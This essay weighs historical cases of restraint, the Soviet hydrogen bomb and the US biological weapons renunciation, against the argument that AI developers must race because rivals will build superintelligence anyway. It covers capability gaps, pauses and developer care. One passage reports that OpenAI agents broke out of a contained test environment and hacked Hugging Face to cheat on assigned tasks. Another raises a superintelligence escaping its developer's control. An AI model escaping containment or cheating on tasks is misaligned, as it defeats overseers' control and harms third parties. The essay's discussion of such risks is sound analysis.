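The Soviets had been studying the hydrogen bomb for years, largely because they knew that Americans were. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the later Soviet bomb, writes that intelligence about American research began to arrive in 1945. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over detailed plans for an American design, and that June the Soviet government ordered scientists to find out whether such a bomb was feasible. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in one of the new research groups, soon thought of a design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which became known as the Layer Cake.

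A conference in June 1949 produced recommendations for the next stage. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the nuclear programme, made no new administrative decisions on them until the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov records in *The Race Accelerates* that a senior committee took up the matter within four days of the announcement, and that on 26 February the government ordered its scientists to build the bomb.

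The Soviets might still have built a hydrogen bomb if Truman had said no. They already had a promising design and a team working on it, and for part of 1949 they were busy preparing their first atomic test. But the order of events undermines the idea that they were already racing and that the United States had to catch up.

The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb, an 80-ton device called Mike, on 1 November 1952. It yielded about 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested the Layer Cake on 12 August 1953. It was small enough for an aircraft to carry, but it yielded only 0.4 megatons and lacked the two-stage design that allowed Mike and its successors to be almost arbitrarily powerful. The Soviets tested their first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955.

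#### York's case that the United States could have waited

York asks what would have happened if the United States had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored its example. He assumes that the Americans would have noticed the Layer Cake test in August 1953 and started a crash programme. Even at the pace of the real programme, they would have tested a two-stage bomb by April 1956, and he thinks better computers and continued work on boosted bombs might have saved several months.

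| | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In York's worst case, the Soviets would have been ahead by a few months. He considers this harmless because it usually takes years to turn a successful prototype into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. It had also tested an ordinary half-megaton fission bomb in November 1952, which was at least as powerful as the Layer Cake. In his most probable case, the Soviets would have taken longer because they would have had no American test to show them that a better design existed.

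Goncharov's account, which York could not have read in 1975, partly supports that last assumption. Soviet scientists had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike, but had grown pessimistic. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb, which convinced them that an effective method existed. They discovered it in March and April.

Other evidence suggests that York underestimated the Soviets. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue that the Layer Cake helped the Soviets work out their two-stage design, and reject the common American view that it was a dead end. They also report that by August 1955 the Soviets had a larger version of the Layer Cake ready, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. So even without a hint from American tests, the Soviets might have had a few very powerful bombs by the mid-1950s. This makes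 York's date of 1957 or 1958 doubtful, but it weakens his worst case less, because that case already assumes that the Soviets would have succeeded in 1955.

York's American timetable also has a weakness. In 1950 nobody knew how to build a two-stage bomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of the method in 1951, during the final calculations for a fusion experiment that the government had ordered in response to the Soviet atomic test. York assumes that somebody would have had much the same idea after a later start, but it might have taken longer. If it had, his case would depend on his other claim, that a country with a large stock of atomic bombs could safely be second. The committee had made the same claim in 1949, without hindsight.

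#### Sakharov's reply

Sakharov, later a dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner, thought the committee had misjudged Stalin's government. The encyclopedia site EncycloSearch quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as either "a clever feint" or stupidity. He believed they would have continued their own work and taken advantage of it in either case. In his memoirs, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he recalled an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable" and described his position at the time as almost a mirror image of Teller's.

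Sakharov and York mostly answer different questions, though people often set them against each other. Sakharov says that the Soviets would have gone ahead. York assumes this in both of his imagined histories and asks how much harm would have followed. Refuting York would require showing that the Soviets could have turned a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. Stalin could not have done so, since he died in March 1953, before the Layer Cake test.

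If Sakharov was right, the majority's hope that the United States could limit war by its example was mistaken. York's version of that hope was that the delay might, at best, have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have agreed to control the weapon. He put the chance at much less than even but thought it worth a small risk. Sakharov's judgment carries weight because he knew the Soviet programme from the inside. But he was guessing about a situation that never arose, and Beria's inaction in 1949 suggests that Soviet leaders felt less urgency before Truman's announcement than after it.

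Going ahead did not give the United States a lasting monopoly. Goncharov says that by 1955 the Soviets were level with the Americans and ahead in some respects, having been first to drop a thermonuclear bomb from an aircraft. York would have replied that the United States could still make far more bombs. On either account, acting first did not prevent the Soviet weapon, so premise 3 of the replacement argument failed even though premise 1 was probably true.

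### Biological weapons

In 1969 the United States already had biological weapons, so restraint meant giving them up. President Nixon had ordered the first full review of the programme in more than 15 years, and the reviewers concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (25 November 1969), he warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics and that their effects might be uncontrollable. He said the United States would renounce them, limit its biological research to defence, such as immunisation, and plan the disposal of its stocks. He made none of this conditional on Soviet actions.

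Nixon supported a British proposal for an international ban, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. Nixon had already said that restraint would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy" and American intelligence would watch other countries' programmes carefully.

The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that at about the time of Nixon's decision, Soviet leaders did the opposite and decided to set up a large programme based on new biotechnology. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme grew to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, hidden behind civilian bodies such as the Ministry of Health.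 Western governments learned the programme's full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

American restraint was also less clear to the Soviets than Nixon's announcement suggests. In the late 1960s, the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped. Some Soviet officials may therefore have thought they were copying their rival when they were taking advantage of its restraint.

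Whether Nixon's restraint failed depends on its purpose. If he hoped the Soviets would follow his example, it failed. He was also too confident in American intelligence, which missed the scale of the Soviet programme for about two decades. But he had not made American safety depend on Soviet honesty, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and his reviewers thought biological weapons added little to them. American governments did not restart their own offensive programme after learning the truth, which is better evidence than anything Nixon said in advance that they felt no less safe without it.

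The Soviet programme was still dangerous. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept part of the programme after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet Union did go ahead, and did worse than the United States in this respect, but American biological weapons would have removed neither danger. They might have given Soviet planners another reason to expand, and they would have added a second set of laboratories from which germs could escape.

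### What decided the three cases

Decision-makers knew little about their rivals in all three cases. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress, but American officials expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, the committee was too doubtful about the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and American intelligence missed most of the biological programme. Talk of a dangerous rival is sometimes just an excuse, but a cautious developer can't assume that it is.

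A country that holds back can partly make up for knowing little about its rival if it will get a clear warning, such as a nuclear test. Wellerstein and Geist report that by September 1953 American physicists had examined fallout from the Layer Cake, found that the bomb used enriched uranium, and concluded that it was not a two-stage design. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory and gives no comparable signal.

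A warning helps only those who can act on it in time. The United States could have waited on the hydrogen bomb because it had weapons laboratories, trained staff and related research under way. York's argument would be much weaker for a country that had dismissed its physicists. Preparing to catch up is a kind of action and may alarm a rival, but it makes the rival's first move less harmful. In the waiting test, this raises *r*, the chance of a good outcome if the rival goes first, which is a reason to wait longer.

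The harm a country would suffer from being second mattered most. If Germany had obtained the only atomic bomb in 1944, it might have forced Britain to surrender, so the Allies had good reason to start work even if they thought a German bomb unlikely. Once the United States had a large nuclear arsenal, it could accept a greater chance that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb first, and near certainty that someone would cheat on a biological weapons ban.

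These judgments rest on only three cases, and any account of what would have happened otherwise is a guess. After more than forty years without a world war, Sakharov said that the balance of terror may have helped to prevent one, but that he was not at all sure.

### Where the comparison with superintelligence breaks down

The reassuring part of the nuclear history depends on retaliation, since a country facing a hydrogen bomb could still use the atomic bombs it already had. A superintelligence might prevent retaliation by finding a way to disable a rival's weapons or computers first. Being second could then be fatal, because the committee's reply that an older arsenal would be enough would no longer hold.

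But going first with superintelligence is also more dangerous than it was with hydrogen bombs. The United States could build and store the bombs with little risk of destroying itself, and the main danger was that people would decide to use them. A superintelligence could escape its developer's control even if nobody wanted a catastrophe. The threat of retaliation may deter a hostile government, but it would not make a badly trained system safe. The first mover has more to gain than the United States did in 1950 but also more to fear from its own success, and the nuclear record does not show which matters more.

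York's timetable is also hard to apply to AI, because he relied on the years it takes to turn a successful test into an arsenal. A developer that has finished training an AI system can run many copies of it as soon as it has enough computers, so a lead of a few months might have much larger effects. A follower would also get less warning. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but training leaves no fallout from which outsiders could work out what a system can do. In this respect, a secret AI project would be more like the Soviet biological programme than a bomb test.

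Washington was also watching one main rival in each case. With several rivals, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead, even if each is fairly cautious. If five rivals each independently had a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

Finally, these weapons were easier to give up than advanced AI would be. The General Advisory Committee knew of no peaceful use for the Super, and Nixon could end the biological weapons programme without ending medical research. An AI company sells the same kind of system that it fears a rival will build, so it could lose customers and investors by pausing, even if the rival never builds anything dangerous.

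## Would today's AI rivals go ahead, and how soon?

Unlike historians of the bomb, AI developers have to judge their rivals now, from test scores, company announcements and official statements.

"They will do it anyway" is true only if the rival is close behind the leader, able to continue without copying the leader's work, and willing to build a superintelligence and give it power. Even if all of that is true, the leader's restraint might still delay the point at which a superintelligence gains power, so anyone who calls restraint pointless must also think the delay is worth little.

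### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can measure the gap between two developers backward, as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability, or forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The replacement argument depends on the forward gap, because that is how long the leader could stop before a rival caught up. But the forward gap has to be forecast, so most published figures measure the backward gap.

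#### Between American companies

The leading American companies are close in AI capability. On 23 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

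The companies' ranking also changes quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI was nearly six months behind the industry's trend line on another index, and by December it was about a month and a half ahead. If one American company stopped today, another would probably match its best public model within weeks or a few months. If the company that stopped was not in the lead, the frontier might not slow at all.

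#### Between the United States and China

The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It measured the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score and accounts for how hard each test is.

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which seemed to have nearly caught up with the US frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

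The same post also estimates when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations on 7 April. On the trend for all Chinese companies, the first match would come about 11 months after that date, with a likely range of roughly nine to 14 months. On Moonshot's own trend, it would take about eight and a half months. More than three months had already passed when Kimi K3 appeared.

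Researchers disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models will close. If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never catch up on the ECI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to as much as nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and companies crack down on copying.

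#### Between closed and open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of a model's weights a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on the ECI.

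Governments pay particular attention to hacking skills. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

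| Follower and leader | Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | ECI (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models | ECI (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Chinese trend and Mythos Preview, looking forward | ECI (scaling01) | July 2026 | about 9 to 14 months |
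| Open-weight and closed models | ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | Government tests (AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |

#### Why the estimates disagree

Kimi K3 was about six weeks, three months or five months behind, depending on the index. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was strong at those, but on the FrontierMath test of advanced mathematics it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. It was also weak at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers British and American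 government tests, including one that gave models a known software flaw and measured whether they could build a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

Developers can also train their models to do well on popular tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by about four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Old tests also become too easy, so SemiAnalysis rescales the scores to make the best result in each period 100.

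Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). This figure doesn't measure time, so closing a gap of that size could take a few weeks or many months, depending on how fast both sides improve.

Release dates also make the gap hard to measure. By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the true gap.

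The broader indexes are probably a better guide for forecasting superintelligence than those dominated by coding. They suggest that the United States leads China by between four months and a year. But no index measures how soon a company could build a superintelligence, which may depend heavily on computing power. As scaling01 points out, two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one could run many more copies.

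### How much followers depend on the leader

If the leader stops, a follower that works independently will keep its pace, but one that mostly copies the leader may slow down. Copying can happen by several routes, together called diffusion.

Publication is the most open way for followers to learn from a leader. A research paper can give them a method, and a product launch can show them that an approach works. The American bomb test of March 1954 gave Soviet physicists that kind of evidence, and they found their own two-stage design within weeks. Releasing a model's weights shares more, because anyone can study the model and build on it, as some American companies do with Chinese models.

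A follower can also copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, it trains its own model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such copying to Chinese companies, but according to scaling01, nobody knows how much the copying helps them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that distillation matters. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American companies' scores, even though American companies have more computing power and better models to help with research. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for popular tests, or luck among the two fastest-growing companies. Catching up may also be easier than exploring, because the leader has already shown which directions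 work.

Researchers who change companies can take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and what fixed them. A pause might increase this spread of knowledge if researchers who want to train larger models leave for a company that is still doing so. Theft is potentially the fastest way for a rival to catch up. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs had passed on. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove the leader's advantage in a day, provided they had the computers to run it.

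If the leader pauses training and publishing, it produces nothing new to copy, but its rivals can still learn from its old papers and distil the models it already sells. They can also keep hiring its staff and trying to break into its computers. A pause would therefore slow a dependent follower mainly after it had nearly caught up, because until then it could still learn from the leader's existing work.

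### Whether rivals want to build superintelligence

High test scores don't show that a company is trying to build a superintelligence, much less that it would put one in charge of anything. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, which give customers reasons to buy the product. Moonshot may have larger ambitions, but its ranking doesn't establish that.

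The evidence about the American companies is better. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown as AI approached the point where it could improve itself without human oversight. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, sooner or later someone will. This belief may lead people to go ahead even if they would prefer that nobody did.

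The number of possible rivals also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. With so many developers, one company's caution is unlikely to determine what China does. But the Chinese government could restrain all of them at once, so their number matters less if Beijing decides that superintelligence threatens its control.

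#### The American government

American officials have mostly treated China as a reason to continue developing AI. On 15 September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said companies should be accountable for what they create but the country must stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports both statements.

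Two weeks later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might make a dangerous system less likely, but a company can comply with them and still develop AI at full speed.

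#### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a joint dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). But by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

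The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

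None of these statements commits either country to slow down. But a shared rule about human control would apply directly to any decision by either government to empower a superintelligence, even if both countries keep building better models. It would be hard to check whether humans were really making the decisions.

#### Chinese commentary

The experts quoted in Qi's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, say that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says the companies want a slowdown because Chinese models are improving so fast. He says "they all want others to slow down while they keep running," and predicts that no company will really slow down.

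A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to spread than of its plans. The suspicion does have some basis, because Amodei combined his call for a slower pace with calls for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation. Someone in Beijing could reasonably notice that both measures would preserve the American lead.

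If Chinese leaders share this view, they may treat an American pause as a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin's government would have treated a promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. But the same article quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who condemned "vicious competition" as well as fear-mongering, and another expert who wants major economies to coordinate. The evidence makes it likely that Chinese companies would keep improving their models during an American pause, but it shows much less about whether China would put a superintelligence in charge of anything important.

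### Whether delay alone is worth having

The leader's pause might give everyone more time even if a rival would eventually go ahead regardless. The executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, argued in an online forum that a pause by the United States alone would slow development worldwide. She said other countries would take longer to reach the same insights without American frontier research to imitate.

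A critic in the same discussion thought that an early American pause would make a catastrophe more likely unless a firm international agreement backed it. The critic expected China to close the gap, leaving the United States less room to pause later, when very powerful AI was near and safety work mattered most. Another participant objected that China would slow down too, since it copies models and smuggles chips. The critic partly agreed, but still expected the gap to narrow and the slowdown to come mostly early, when it would do less good.

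The two positions are more compatible than they look. In a hypothetical example, the United States is six months ahead and pauses for a year.

| China's speed during the pause | Delay to the world's most advanced AI | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | China 6 months ahead |
| Half of normal | 12 months | Level |
| A quarter of normal | 12 months | United States 3 months ahead |

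At half speed, the pause delays the whole world by a year, as the director says, and uses up the American lead, as the critic says. They disagree about whether a year now is worth more than six months later.

Whether an early or a late delay is better depends on what people would do with the time. An early delay helps if researchers can make progress on today's models or governments can use the year to negotiate. A later one is more useful if the most important tests need systems close to superintelligence, as Irving's doubts about evidence from weaker models suggest. But saving the lead for a later delay helps only if the leader then stops.

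One forum participant suggested imagining that China credibly paused on its own, then asking how many of the benefits an American pause would also bring. It would bring some, such as less pressure on the other side to hurry. But, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only a pause by the leader would hold back the most advanced AI systems.

These calculations are about whole countries. If a single American company paused, other American companies could continue, so the delay would probably be only weeks, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Unless the pause persuades others to join, the delay would do very little good.

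### What happened when developers held back in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI briefly stopped some training, Anthropic limited who could use a model, and Moonshot removed some of a model's abilities.

#### OpenAI's pauses

That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). A research model later gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

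Rivals did not stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Raschka's dates, just as the first pause was due to end, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. But companies prepare such releases for months, so these would almost certainly have come out anyway.

OpenAI did not obviously lose its place either. Its GPT-6 Astra was level with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated computer network in every completed run, though the institute had not yet tested other companies' latest models on that network. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for about two weeks to fix a specific problem and remain competitive, but they were too short to show whether rivals would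 overtake a company that stopped for a year.

#### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Those organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier simulated attack on a small company's network.

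OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.5, almost at once. The institute says that this model also made one of the largest jumps it had seen on such tasks that spring. OpenAI had very probably trained GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced the restriction, so OpenAI was working in parallel, not responding to Anthropic's restraint. On 9 June, after the public had waited nine weeks, Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. By scaling01's estimate, the two were almost equal in general ability.

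Open-weight developers took longer to catch up. Kimi K3 was still far behind on hacking in July. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi model matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had some months to repair software before anyone could download a model with roughly this level of skill.

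This case supports both the view that rivals soon reach the same capability and the view that a few months' delay can be useful. But Anthropic restricted only the use of a finished model while it went on developing others, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a company refused to build its next model.

#### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot measured how well its new model could write working attacks on software, then deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent.

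Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability in one skill when the model was otherwise close to the best in the world. This is weak evidence against the idea that a follower will always take every capability it can get. But the reduction was small compared with the gain since Kimi K3, and it did the company little harm in its main markets, such as coding.

Closed American models were already stronger at hacking, so no rival had to fill the gap. Even the reduced model matched Anthropic's June model on the institute's three networks. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so others could try to train the missing skill back in.

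## Who is the less careful developer?

Rivals would probably keep improving their models while one developer paused. This counts against pausing only if their result would be worse than the careful developer's own.

### Three ways to be worse

A rival may be more likely to lose control of its system, or it may have worse aims. It can also be less accountable, so that outsiders could not find out how it was using its power or make it stop. Accountability matters even when a developer has good aims, because those aims can change when a company replaces its chief executive or a government loses an election.

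The invented figures below compare three developers, each better on some of these counts than on others. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of keeping control multiplied by the chance of good use. Good use depends on the developer's aims and accountability.

| Developer | Keeps control | Uses it well if so | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful dictatorship | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Well-meaning but careless company | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
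| Careful company with little oversight | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The dictatorship is the most likely to keep control but has the worst chance of a good outcome. The ranking also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is so easy that all three developers keep control, the careless company becomes the best. If it is so hard that each developer's chance of keeping control falls to a tenth of the figure shown, all three have about a 4 to 6 per cent chance of a good outcome, and it hardly matters who goes first. Differences in care therefore matter most to people who think alignment is difficult but possible. Mowshowitz respects the view that alignment is close to hopeless in a race, but is not fully convinced.

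Anthropic has a mixed record. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, ranks it first overall among nine AI companies and notes that it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But the index's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". When pressed about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that a human had kept the final decision. Even a company that tests its models thoroughly may be unable to account for what a powerful customer does with them.

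### The symmetry objection

Nearly every competitor can make the replacement argument about the others. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who think superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. If they all act on this conclusion, they create the race they feared.

Suppose two equally careful companies would each have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if they acted now, and a 5 per cent chance if they waited two years. Staff at each company know their own precautions well and hear mostly bad news about the other, so they put their own risk at 20 per cent and the rival's at 40. As in the first example, going first then looks better once the rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to go ahead. Each company expects the other to go ahead, because the other can make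 the same argument, so both act. If each puts its own system in charge of something, the combined risk is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 per cent. If both had waited, it would have been about 10 per cent.

One company may still be more careful than its competitors. But the objection does show that a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence of this, since people at a company that was wrong would be just as confident.

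#### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin raised a form of this objection in November 2026, when he complained that Plan C amounts to nationalist racing. He compared Alexander's plan with a post by an American technology entrepreneur. The post struck him as openly domineering and jingoistic, and the plan as wise and carefully considered, but in both, the supposed good side speeds up to gain time before the bad side catches up.

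Buterin supports this with an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander himself called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons that ideal. A lead in computing power, for instance, is as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one. He wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted that way, and he suggests that in an ordinary conflict the other side may have equally good reasons for believing in its cause. He has only medium confidence in his argument.

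The two plans differ at the end, since a plain race does not require the leaders to stop and work on safety. But rivals cannot observe an intention to stop, so until the pause comes they see only a company trying to get further ahead. Buterin's criticism is therefore strongest against promises that nobody can check, and weaker against a company that has made a binding commitment outsiders can verify.

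#### Alexander's reply

In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he still prefers a mutual pause, and he accepts that the safety-minded companies may fail to arrange the smaller pause he would fall back on. But he rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, people should press the better side to surrender. Similarly, he thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he thinks both American parties are vicious but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil.

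A further reply underlying these analogies is that some competitors may really be more careful than others. Both sides in a war usually claim to be in the right, but outsiders can still judge between them.

Pace answers with his own analogies. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had foiled the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

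Much of the difference lies in who is choosing. Pace's government can stop both groups, whereas a Ukrainian soldier who deserts can only weaken one side. The American government could restrain every American company, so if one says it must build because the others will, a law binding them all is an obvious alternative. No government has that power over both the United States and China. The symmetry objection is therefore harder to answer within one country than between two.

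#### Care that depends on position

A developer's care may also be less fixed than either side assumes. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) opposes SURA on the grounds that precautions are expensive. A company needs a lead and some market power to spend more on monitoring, or to delay training when something looks risky. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the followers would catch up and companies would take more risks.

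This is an argument for protecting a lead, but it also weakens premise 2. If developers are careful because they are ahead, a rival that took the lead might become more careful, and the company it overtook might become less so. Comparing developers would then require predicting how each would behave in the other's position, and their records so far are not enough to do that.

### The unilateralist's curse

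Even if every developer had good aims and similar skill, the one that acted first would probably not be typical. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for all twenty. When several well-meaning actors judge independently and any one of them can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic one.

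In their model, *N* actors each estimate the value of an action that would in fact do harm, and each estimate contains a random error. If *p* is the chance that any one actor wrongly judges the action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

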